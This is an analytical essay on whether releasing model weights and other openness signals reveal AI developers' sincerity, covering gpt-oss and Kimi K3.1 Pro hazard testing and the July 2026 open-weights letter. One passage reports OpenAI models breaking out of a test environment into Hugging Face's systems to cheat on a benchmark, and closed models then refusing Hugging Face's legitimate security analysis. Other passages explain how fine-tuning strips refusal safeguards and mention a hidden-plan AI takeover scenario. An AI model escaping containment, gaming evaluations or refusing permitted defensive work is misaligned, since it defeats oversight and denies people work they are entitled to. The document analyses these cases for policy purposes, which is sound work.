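| Tied hands | Later | The sender pays nothing | A public threat that would embarrass a leader who backed down | A public promise to release the next model |
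| Installment | Later | None | Running the base year after year | Sales lost to copies of released weights |
| Reducible | At the time of the signal | The sender recovers some or all of the cost | Bomb shelters, which make a later war less costly | A deposit that the developer gets back if it publishes its test results |

Most real signals combine several kinds of cost, and so does a weight release. The main cost is the revenue the developer loses month after month as people run their own copies, which is an installment cost. A developer that cares about misuse also bears the harm in installments, because people can go on misusing the copies for years. Preparing the files and documentation is a sunk cost, but usually a small one. The cost of training the model doesn't count, because the developer has paid it whether or not it releases the weights.

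Quek distinguishes installments that the sender can stop paying from those it cannot. The losses from releasing a model's weights are of the second kind because the developer cannot recall the copies, though these losses shrink when a better model replaces the old one. A policy of releasing every future model is of the first kind because the company can drop it whenever it becomes too expensive. Quek suggests that a sender making this sort of commitment may also need to tie its hands, for instance with a promise that would be painful to break. Releasing one model therefore hardly commits a developer to releasing the next.

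### Which costs do people find convincing?

Quek tested the four kinds in experiments with 1,707 American adults, recruited in December 2017 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. All participants read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each then read about one kind of cost, set at random to 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". In the version with reducible costs, X would get the full amount back if it carried out its threat. Participants rated how likely X was to do so, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). Their average ratings were as follows.

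| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Threats were more believable at a high cost than at no cost when the cost was sunk, tied-hands or reducible. For installment costs, this difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.147), though a high cost did slightly better than a low one. A low cost helped only when it was reducible. For the other three kinds, the average was a little lower at a cost of 2 than at 0, but these differences could also be due to chance. Quek connects this with political scientist James Fearon's idea that a half-hearted signal may show that the sender is unwilling to bear the cost of a larger one.

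If people judge developers in the same way, a minor release may earn a company no more trust than a free statement. A major release may earn less trust than one would expect from its total cost, because the company pays most of that cost in installments. But the participants were judging threats of war between unnamed countries. Quek also told them the exact cost, whereas the public seldom knows how much revenue a developer has given up.

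The experiments measured what people believe, which may differ from what they have reason to believe. In the tied-hands and reducible versions, Quek told participants that X would end up bearing the cost only if it failed to carry out its threat, so they knew bluffing would cost more. In the sunk-cost version, X could not recover the cost either way, yet a high cost still made the threat more believable. Participants may have assumed a bluffing country would be less willing to pay, or responded to the expense alone. An audience that responds to expense alone would also admire the developer that releases a model with an expected harm of 12.

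People can make the opposite mistake and ignore an informative signal. In an earlier study by Quek, some senders in a game had more reason to fight than others. The senders with more reason to fight were more likely to pay a sunk cost, as the theory predicts, but receivers backed down equally often whether or not the sender had paid.

Reducible costs did best in the 2017 experiments, but they may reveal the least about character. A country that recovers its money only by carrying out its threat has a new reason to carry it out. Similarly, a developer that would forfeit a large deposit by hiding its test results has a reason to publish them even if it cares only about money. Outsiders can then rely on the developer more, but they don't learn whether it is sincere.

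### Why reassurance is harder than making threats

A developer that professes concern for the public is trying to reassure people, whereas Quek's countries were trying to frighten each other. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that reassurance is systematically harder than coercion. A government that intends to fight loses nothing by staking its reputation on a threat, because it will never have to back down. But even a sincere government usually has to give something up to signal peaceful intent. For example, a peaceful country that cuts its army to calm a neighbour becomes more vulnerable to everyone else.

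Peaceful countries tend to send weak signals because strong ones hurt them, and hostile countries can easily copy the weak ones. Sincere AI developers face a similar difficulty. In the model, release lowers the sincere developer's payoff by 6 even in the favourable case, so it will not release for a smaller reward. It may need the revenue it would lose to pay for safety research or to keep up with less careful rivals. It will prefer gestures that hurt it less, and insincere developers who imitate it will prefer them too.

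Promises do less to make assurances credible than to make threats credible. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished leaders less for breaking assurances to a foreign country than for failing to carry out threats, or did not punish them for broken assurances at all. A developer that breaks a promise of openness is more likely to face an angry reaction if its own customers or staff care about the promise than if only outside campaigners do.

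When an actor's power is growing, its present behaviour is also a poor guide to how it will act later. Yoder writes that American observers in the early 2000s struggled to judge China's intentions because even a hostile China would have cooperated while it needed trade to grow. A young AI company that publishes freely while it needs recruits and attention may be similarly hard to judge, because it gives up little by publishing and nobody has yet seen how it behaves when it has more to lose.

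It is also hard to know which motive a signal reflects. China's conduct in the South China Sea could come from national pride or from a wish to control trade routes, and only the second would greatly worry the United States. Similarly, a company might release its model's weights because it believes in sharing or because it wants to undercut a competitor. Someone who wants to know how the company will treat the public needs to know which motive it had.

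A costly act can also fail to separate sincere senders from insincere ones when the insincere gain more from being believed. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use Quek's four kinds of cost to ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive country gains more from reassuring its rivals than a restrained one does, because it gets the chance to dominate them. It will therefore accept any sunk or installment cost that the restrained country would accept, so rivals cannot use either kind of cost to tell the two apart.

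The same could happen with developers. Suppose a good reputation is worth 8 to the sincere developer and 12 to the insincere one, which plans to use it to escape regulation. When the expected harm is 2, releasing costs them 6 and 10 respectively, so both release. Releasing costs the insincere developer more, as Spence requires, but its extra reward makes up for the difference.

Patell and Guest find reducible costs more promising, and suggest that a country could place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke a promise. The assets would have to be worth more than the country could gain by breaking the promise, so the amount would be very large if the country stood to gain world domination. A developer could more easily put up enough to back an ordinary promise about publication.

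Yoder thinks reassurance is possible. In one strategy he discusses, a country keeps up limited opposition to a rising rival whatever the rival does, so that a hostile rival gains less by pretending to be friendly. Regulators could apply this to AI by inspecting every developer equally closely, whether or not it publishes its weights. If that cut the insincere developer's reward in the last example from 12 to 9 and left the sincere one's at 8, only the sincere developer would release its weights.

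### How rewards wear out a signal

Praising developers for openness can also stop openness from being evidence of sincerity. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) uses the term *beneficence signalling* for all the ways AI developers show, or appear to show, that their work will benefit society. These include ethical principles, audits, test scores and visible decisions not to do something. What any of these acts means depends on who performs it and why, and both can change once other people start to reward it.

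Rosenstock connects this with Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the standard example, a colonial policy in India paid a bounty for dead cobras. Each dead cobra meant one fewer snake at large until people began breeding cobras to collect the money.

The model shows how this could happen to openness. With an expected harm of 2 and a reward of 8, only sincere developers release. Once observers notice that open developers are trustworthy, they praise them more, which raises the reward to 11. This exceeds the insincere developer's cost of 10, so insincere developers release too, and observers can no longer use a release to tell the two types apart.

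In Spence's job market, employers eventually correct such mistakes because they see how well their recruits work and adjust their pay offers. People who judge AI developers may never get that feedback, since a company's motives can stay hidden as long as safety and profit do not conflict. They could therefore keep rewarding releases long after releases have stopped being evidence of sincerity, and keep suspecting developers that refuse.

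Signals can keep some of their meaning even when some senders deceive. Rosenstock gives the example of a customer who finds that a bag of rice labelled 5 kg holds only 2 kg. The customer blames the seller but still trusts weight labels in general, as long as such frauds are rare. Small deceptions last longer than large ones because people are less likely to notice them or to change their habits in response.

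A signal also lasts longer if it is hard to fake. Some gazelles leap high when they see a predator, which shows that they are fit because an unfit gazelle could not do it. Poisonous frogs warn predators with bright colours, but harmless frogs can copy these. Published weights are hard to fake, like the gazelle's leap, because anyone can download and run them, so a company can hardly pretend to have released a working model. But any developer that has a model can release it, whatever its motives, so a release proves only that the model is available.

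For this reason, Rosenstock advises people who demand transparency to ask which fact the published item would reveal, and for what purpose. A company can release a lot of accurate information and still mislead people by leaving out the part that matters. Rosenstock also cautions against treating every misleading signal as deliberate deceit, since people may read into an act something its author never meant to convey.

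### Combining imperfect signals

A costly act can still be evidence of sincerity even if insincere developers sometimes perform it, and several such acts together can be strong evidence. *Decoding Intentions*, a brief on signals in AI policy from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls signals noisy but necessary. Patell and Guest expect that no single measure would reassure a rival country, but that several together might. Rivals are usually uncertain about American intentions, so the United States may only need to make them somewhat more confident.

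Combining signals works best when each would hurt an insincere developer in a different way. Suppose a developer releases the model with an expected harm of 2 and withholds the one with an expected harm of 12. The release has a likelihood ratio of 1.4. Sincere developers withhold the dangerous model 80% of the time and insincere ones 50%, so withholding it has a ratio of 1.6. If the rewards for the two decisions are independent, the ratios multiply to 2.24, and an observer who initially put the probability of sincerity at 50% should raise it to about 69%.

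The pattern would be stronger evidence if both models earned the same revenue. An insincere developer ignores the harm, so it would then release both or neither. The more dangerous model often earns more, so the comparison works best between models with similar revenue.

Observers can also look for sacrifices that put nobody at risk. If a company publishes an embarrassing safety result that helps no attacker, it loses sales but causes almost no harm. With a loss of 10 and a harm of zero, the sincere developer counts this as a loss of 4 and the insincere one as a loss of 10, and the likelihood ratio is again 1.6. Together with the two decisions about weights, publishing the result would raise the estimate of sincerity to about 78%. The estimate should rise less if the company planned all three as a single publicity campaign.

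## What publication can put into the world

Releasing a model counts in a developer's favour only if the expected harm is small compared with the revenue the developer gives up. To estimate that harm, an observer has to ask what people could do with the published item that they can't already do, and whether anyone could stop them. The answers for a model's weights are very different from those for a research paper or a company's rulebook.

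### Why released weights are hard to control

Nobody can take back a published paper or model weights that others have downloaded. But a paper's readers still have to turn it into something that works, while anyone who downloads the weights already has the finished model.

The maker of a closed model can watch for suspicious requests, ban the people who send them, fix its safeguards when someone gets around them, and withdraw the model as a last resort. It permanently loses these options if it releases the weights, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute.

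The main safeguard left is the model's own training to refuse harmful requests. People can remove it by training the model further, but often they don't need to. When AISI tested recent open-weight models on hacking tasks, refusals hardly slowed the testers down. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and reported in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write *exploits*, programs that take advantage of flaws in other software. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless data eroded a model's safety training.

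Once people run a model on their own machines, its developer can't see what they do with it. The licence may forbid some uses, but a developer can hardly enforce it against users it can't identify. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta's models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited this. Without monitoring, some serious misuse could also go unnoticed, which weakens the argument that open-weight models must be safe because few people have reported it.

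A developer therefore has to judge, before release, the most dangerous version of the model that anyone else could make from it.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained away the model's refusals, then trained it further to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Other developers had usually measured how often the version they were about to publish refused unsafe requests.

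The researchers compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It also scored below o3 in hacking. Among open-weight models, it was usually the most capable in biology, but not by much. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it averaged about 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the "High" level in either field.

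The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain those models in the same way. But the test covered only one kind of attacker. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed the test's design, notes that OpenAI did not ask it to consider attackers with more resources, or cases such as a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the new weights.

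The test is still much better evidence than a refusal rate. It gave OpenAI a specific reason, which readers can dispute, to think the release would do little harm. It also showed that one precaution had achieved little. OpenAI had roughly halved the material from several biology datasets before training gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that cut.

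### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot took a similar precaution in 2026, this time against hacking. Its models had become better at writing exploits as their training grew, although nobody had set out to teach them this. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced the skill to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in a later stage of training. For the open release of K3.1 Pro, the company removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

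Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts, using an in-house test in which models try to exploit real, recently disclosed software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model 81%, and the older K3 33.3%. The cuts therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3.

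Moonshot's stated aim, though, was only to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, not to make the model harmless. By its own count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. The uncut Kimi would have beaten that score but the released version did not, so on these figures Moonshot met that aim.

Outsiders can't check an in-house test, and its scores depend heavily on which tasks it contains. Moonshot counts a task as solved only if the model manages to run code of its choice on the target. K3 did this in a third of Moonshot's tasks. UK AISI and CAISI gave it 41 tasks involving flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, and it did this in none of them, while the best closed models managed about 20. Moonshot's tasks were probably easier, so a score of 81% doesn't mean that K3.1 Pro could break into most systems. K3 still completed a simulated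 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, although that network had no active defenders.

Moonshot's figures also apply to the model as released, whereas OpenAI tested what an attacker could turn a model into. Tse and colleagues call filtering training data one of the most durable defences, citing studies in which filtered models resisted harmful retraining far better than models patched afterwards. Filtering may be less durable against hacking, which builds on the ordinary programming skill that Moonshot kept.

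### How far open-weight models lag behind

The harm a release adds also depends on what attackers can already use. If a more capable open-weight model is available, one more release makes little difference. The lag between open and closed models matters too, because it gives security teams time to use the better closed models to find and repair flaws before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

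Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag as the time from when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score to when the open model's weights became public. Others have used different tests and methods.

| Measurement | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI in 2024, cited by Özcan and colleagues | Various tasks | 5 to 22 months |
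| AISI, models released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | General ability | 64 days |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | General ability | 175 days |

These figures suggest a lag of about two to seven months in 2026. AISI found the lag had narrowed for hacking, but Raschka's numbers show no steady trend for general ability, since Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind when it was released in 2024. The lag also grows until the next open release. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. All these comparisons leave out stronger models that companies have not released to the public.

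According to Maier, Moonshot justified releasing K3.1 Pro by arguing that it lagged behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. That lag would mean the release added little danger if attackers could already misuse the closed models freely. But if safeguards and monitoring on the closed models stop many attackers, a less capable open-weight model can still add a lot of danger.

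Comparisons with other open-weight models have a different weakness. Tse and colleagues point out that small increases in risk can add up over many releases. If each developer goes only slightly further than the last, each can truthfully call its own contribution small while the total risk becomes large.

### Comparing the hazards of different items

Weights get most of the attention, but other items can reveal more about a developer's motives. The table gives rough judgements for a leading developer.

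| Item | Hazard of publishing it | Evidence about motives |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | High and permanent if the model has dangerous abilities | Ambiguous, since safety and profit can both favour refusal |
| Training methods | Moderate and delayed | Weak, since the methods are valuable trade secrets |
| Vulnerability findings | High before a fix exists, low once users have installed it | Moderate, depending on whom the developer warns and when |
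| Safety research | Usually low, but higher for work on defeating safeguards | Moderate, and stronger if the results are unflattering |
| Evaluation results | Low for scores, higher for full records of successful attacks | Strong if the results could cost the developer sales |
| Internal policies | Very low | Strong if the rules are precise enough to restrict the developer |

People who learn a better training method from a paper still need computing power to use it. Dario Amodei argued in a July 2026 statement for Anthropic that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. If he is right, a published method would be of limited use to anyone short of chips, unless it reduces the number they need.

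The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a different concern in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought that openness about source code and science could make the competition to build advanced AI so close that no developer could win if it used safety measures that slowed it down. On this view, publishing a method could do harm even if every reader meant well. Bostrom expected the short-term effects of openness to be mostly good.

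AI companies increasingly use their models to find flaws in other people's software. Attackers can use the details of a flaw until the software's maker issues a fix and users install it, so security researchers usually warn the maker privately and publish later. Demanding immediate publication would therefore be a poor test of a company's sincerity. A better test is whether the company promptly warns the people affected and follows the same schedule for flaws in its own products.

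Bostrom thought openness about safety measures was plausibly good in both the short and long term. The hardest cases are studies of how safeguards fail, because they help both the people who repair safeguards and the people who want to defeat them. Wallace and colleagues published their results from retraining gpt-oss but described the method only in general terms and kept the retrained weights private. A company can often reduce the risk this way without hiding its findings. A paper about a developer's own failures is better evidence of sincerity than one that makes the developer's models look safe.

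Customers and regulators learn more from **evaluation results** than criminals do. A high score on a hacking test might show criminals which model to choose, but they could find that out by trying several. Moonshot's comparison of its cut and uncut models, for example, gave attackers no method and let Maier see that the cuts were more modest than the announcement suggested. The comparison may therefore be better evidence of Moonshot's candour than the weights are.

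Publishing internal policies makes them harder to bend, so a company that means to follow them loses little by doing it. A rule about when to halt a release is also of almost no use to someone who wants to hurt people. Yet OpenAI kept some of these rules to itself even though it published the weights of gpt-oss. METR had made an urgent request for clear criteria for rating a model "High". OpenAI first described its decision as a holistic process. It later told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biological and chemical risks, but did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had recorded them.

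A sincere company might worry that publishing a numerical threshold would tie it to a test that later proved faulty. METR suggests that a developer could address this by updating its thresholds regularly and sharing them before each evaluation. OpenAI's silence is far from proof of bad faith, but danger to the public does not explain it.

### Does openness help attackers or defenders?

Supporters of open weights often argue from the history of software. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the July industry letter, concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released. But it argues that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks. It also argues that many independent teams will find and repair more flaws than a single company. Moonshot made a similar case for K3.1 Pro, citing teams that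 check old code that rarely gets a security review.

Defenders could also use closed models, which are usually more capable, if the companies that run them allow it. The signatories object that this would let a few providers control critical technology. The dispute is partly about whether defenders can count on those providers for access, at a price they can afford, for as long as they need it.

Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, because the maker can write a fix and send it to every user. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued that nobody should assume the same of AI research. The balance depends on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether attackers would have found the information anyway.

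By these standards, the case for openness is strongest in hacking, where defenders can fix a flaw that an AI model finds, although many organisations install fixes slowly. The case looks weaker in biology. In his statement for Anthropic, Amodei worried that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He disputed the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more, and thought the opposite at least as likely. But he called for settling the question by testing models, both open and closed, before release.

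AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) makes two replies to such fears. The first is that the model is only one of several barriers between an attacker and a victim. Sellers of dangerous materials can check their customers, for instance, and security firms can repair vulnerable systems. This is a good reason to strengthen those barriers, but it doesn't show they are already strong enough. The second reply is that evidence of harm was thin and even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That may have been fair in August 2025, but it is out of date for hacking. In April 2026, two closed models showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023.

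### The harms of secrecy

Withholding a model can do harm too. AI Frontiers warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies depend on AI they must rent from a handful of companies and cannot inspect or adapt. Customers also have to take the provider's word that it keeps their data private.

Closed models can also contain flaws that outsiders cannot find. An AI system might put hidden weaknesses in the code it writes, or favour some political views without its users noticing. The signatories of the July letter add that if most of the economy relies on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure. Popular open-weight models carry some of this risk too. Tse and colleagues note that a flaw in one spreads to the many products built on it.

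Amodei wrote that the most dangerous model may be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese military and security services. Demands for openness would do nothing about such a model, because outsiders would not know it existed.

### Alexander's argument for waiting

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts that open weights will probably prove unsustainable but opposes a campaign to ban them now. He thinks governments rarely act before a disaster but act quickly after one. If criminals use open-weight models to hack on a large scale, the damage may reach billions of dollars, but he expects the public to demand a ban long before society collapses. He therefore thinks campaigners should save their influence for dangers that give no such warning, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, which would hide its plans until it was ready to act.

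Alexander applies the same reasoning to biology. Most bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median attack listed on Wikipedia killed no one. AI would make such attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would probably come first and alarm governments. Alexander admits that attacks may be so rare, and AI progress so fast, that no small attack happens in time to warn them. The median is also a poor guide if the main danger is a single, exceptionally deadly attack.

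A ban could stop new releases but could not remove the copies already in circulation, so society would have to live with whatever the last legal release could do. Alexander also relies on closed models staying about six months ahead, so that the companies running them would have time to issue warnings. Mozilla put the lead at about 4.4 months in September 2026, and Raschka found Kimi K3.1 Pro only 64 days behind when its weights became public.

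Alexander's argument concerns what campaigners should ask of governments. A developer can keep its own model closed without a new law and without using up any of the campaigners' influence. It could agree with everything he writes about bans and still sincerely refuse to publish its weights.

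## Endorsing openness, or releasing part of a system, at little cost

A company can get credit for openness by praising it in public, or by publishing the parts of a system it has the least reason to keep private. Both happen often enough that an observer has to ask what the company gave up in each case.

### The July 2026 letter

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had just come close to the best American models at a much lower price, and the Trump administration was considering action against Chinese open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared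 the letter in his first post on X.

Constantin (2026) reported that day, in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed. Two days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described both companies as warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson said at the time that Chinese progress was not an argument against openness, but that the United States needed a national framework for testing models and managing their risks.

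OpenAI and Google signed the letter over the weekend, although both still offered mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, including Amazon, by programmer Simon Willison's count (*Open letters about AI development*, 2026), but Anthropic had still not signed.

The letter asks the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Nobody who signed promised to release anything, so Google and OpenAI could sign it and keep their strongest models closed without breaking their word.

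Many signatories also stood to gain, and it is easy to favour openness in something that somebody else sells. Axios pointed out that a company's source of income helps predict its view of open weights, and that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that needs its chips. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, turned the demand for openness back on those making it. He asked when Nvidia would open CUDA, the software that programmers use to run their work on its chips, and what Microsoft's support for openness meant for Windows and Office. *一份联名信撕裂AI圈* (Zhong, 2026) reports that developers answered with long lists of projects that the two companies had already opened. Those lists did not include the products Schrittwieser had named.

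### The charges against Anthropic

One of critics' two main complaints about Anthropic's absence was that the company wanted to protect its business. David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump administration on AI, wrote that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". PPC Land, a marketing news site, also relayed an anonymous source's claim that leading laboratories or their allies approached the administration every few months to propose banning open-source models. The source did not name the laboratories.

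Dario Amodei replied on Monday 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated such a ban. He accepted that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. But he disputed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers, and he worried most about biology. He wrote that a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would not stop criminals. He conceded that it would shield American AI companies from competition, but wrote that this "has never been my goal".

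Even if Amodei does oppose a ban, his denial answers only part of the charge, because he supported three other measures that could benefit Anthropic by slowing its rivals. He wanted to keep advanced chips from China, to crack down on large-scale *distillation* (training a model on another model's outputs), and to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. He says distillation helps bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones. Mandatory tests would apply to Anthropic too, but they could be harder for open-weight models to pass if testers considered what people can do after removing a model's safeguards.

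Anthropic has also backed rules that would burden it. Axios reported that it endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, public reports on the findings, and penalties for noncompliance. OpenAI endorsed a later version without those requirements. Anthropic's endorsement is better evidence of sincerity than a statement of principle, since the stricter bill would have imposed those requirements on Anthropic if it had passed. The endorsement could still be protectionist, because a rich company can pay for tests more easily than a small one can.

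In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya argues that complaints about distillation need more explanation when they come from an industry that has itself been sued for training on allegedly pirated books. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. The firm also notes that Anthropic sells models to the American government and military, so its argument about China concerns which state holds the technology. The firm thinks this may be sound American policy but is not a safety argument.

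The other complaint was that Anthropic had been inconsistent. In June the government imposed export controls after a dispute over a security weakness in Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic had to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In a statement that Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, Anthropic protested that the ability in question was "widely available from other models" and that defenders used it every day. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, observed that this was essentially the letter's argument, and that Anthropic had made it on its own behalf six weeks before declining to sign.

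The two positions can be reconciled. In June Anthropic was defending a closed model, which it could monitor, repair and withdraw, and its argument concerned one narrow weakness. In July Amodei rejected a claim about all open-weight models. Still, if an ability's availability elsewhere is a good reason to leave Fable 5 online, it is also a reason to tolerate an open-weight model that adds nothing new. Amodei did not say what should happen to an open model whose dangerous capabilities anyone can already get.

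An incident that same month helped the signatories' case by showing that defenders sometimes need a model that nobody else can switch off. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Axios reported that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the records of the attack, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so the company used open models that it could run itself.

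### Did signing or refusing reveal anything?

Signing the letter carried almost no risk for a developer. Google and OpenAI would face more competition from open models if the letter persuaded the government, but one more signature among dozens could hardly affect the government's decision. Not signing drew public criticism within days, so even a closed developer that privately disliked open weights had good reason to sign.

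Suppose, for illustration, that under this pressure 95% of companies that really favour open weights would sign, as would 85% of those that do not. A signature then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 and raises an observer's estimate that a company favours open weights from 50% to 53%. A refusal has a ratio of one third and lowers the estimate from 50% to 25%. When nearly everyone signs, observers learn mostly from the refusals.

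So critics could fairly infer from Anthropic's absence that it was less enthusiastic about open weights than its rivals claimed to be, and Amodei said as much. Whether his stated reasons were sincere is harder to judge. Google and OpenAI signed even though they also relied on revenue from closed models, which suggests that protecting revenue was not enough by itself to keep a company from signing. A company that cared only about its image would probably have signed too. Amodei had also warned the US Senate about open models three years earlier, as the consultancy SmarterX noted, so he did not invent the concern to explain Anthropic's absence.

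But Anthropic's position differed from theirs in ways that weaken the comparison. OpenAI had released smaller open-weight models, such as gpt-oss, whereas Anthropic had released none, as the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) pointed out. Anthropic's signature would therefore have looked less credible. Anthropic also markets itself to customers as the careful company, so a public stand on safety may help its business. The refusal is modest evidence that Amodei believes what he wrote about the letter, and weaker evidence about what Anthropic would do if safety and revenue conflicted.

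Petitions for caution are similarly weak evidence of sincerity. On 28 July, 1,324 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The petition did not commit any of their employers to slowing down.

### Releasing the parts that cost least

*Open-washing* means claiming credit for openness while withholding the parts that matter. Unlike an endorsement, it involves publishing something, which outsiders may find useful. A developer can limit what it gives up in several ways.

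The most common partial release is to publish weights without training data, which prevents authors from checking whether the developer used their books. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data. Some data also contain personal information or belong to someone else, so a sincere developer may be unable to publish everything, though it could still describe what it used.

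A company can also publish code that nobody else can run. In March 2023 Twitter, now X, released much of the code that selects posts for its users, citing transparency, but withheld the trained models and the data. Outsiders could read how the parts fitted together but could not feed in a set of posts and see which ones the system would promote. The release did reveal the weight of each predicted reaction, with a reply counting 27 times as much as a like, and readers found a label that marked posts by Elon Musk, the company's owner. Twitter's engineers said the label was only for gathering statistics, and they removed it. Readers could not test that explanation on the running system.

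A developer can also use a licence to limit how much a release costs it. Under Meta's licence for its Llama models, any company that had more than 700 million monthly users when a model came out must ask Meta for separate permission. Hardly anyone but Meta's largest competitors has that many, so Meta could give the model to nearly everybody and still deny it to the companies whose use might hurt it most. Meta then risks less revenue by releasing the model, which makes the release weaker evidence of sincerity.

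Finally, a developer can release a model that is small or out of date. SmarterX says that Google typically waits 12 to 18 months before opening the weights of a former frontier model. By then other companies' open-weight models have usually caught up, so Google gives up little revenue. Its open Gemma models are still plainly useful, with more than 300 million downloads. A cautious developer would follow the same schedule because an old model adds little danger, so the delay is consistent with both caution and commercial self-interest.

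### Studies of open-washing

The best-known survey of the practice is *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024), by Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, language researchers at Radboud University. They assessed more than 45 text and image generators on 14 aspects of openness, including training data, code, scientific documentation, licence and means of access. They graded each aspect as open, partly open or closed, since a developer may, for example, describe its data without sharing them.

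Many systems that their makers called open source were open-weight at best. Small research groups and non-profit projects often did better than large companies. BLOOMZ, from an international collaboration of researchers, ranked near the top, and Meta's Llama models ranked low. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse concluded that many companies were avoiding scientific and legal scrutiny by withholding information about their data. They warned against judging openness by any single feature, such as the licence, because a company can satisfy one criterion and neglect the rest.

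Their grades record what outsiders could obtain in 2024, and Mozilla's 2026 survey of open releases suggests the pattern has lasted. Neither survey shows why a developer held something back. If a developer calls a model "open source" but keeps its data secret, the secrecy is good evidence that the label is misleading. To call the developer insincere, an observer also has to believe that it knew how readers would understand the label. Large companies with their own lawyers can seldom claim they didn't know, but a small team might have used the term as others around it did.

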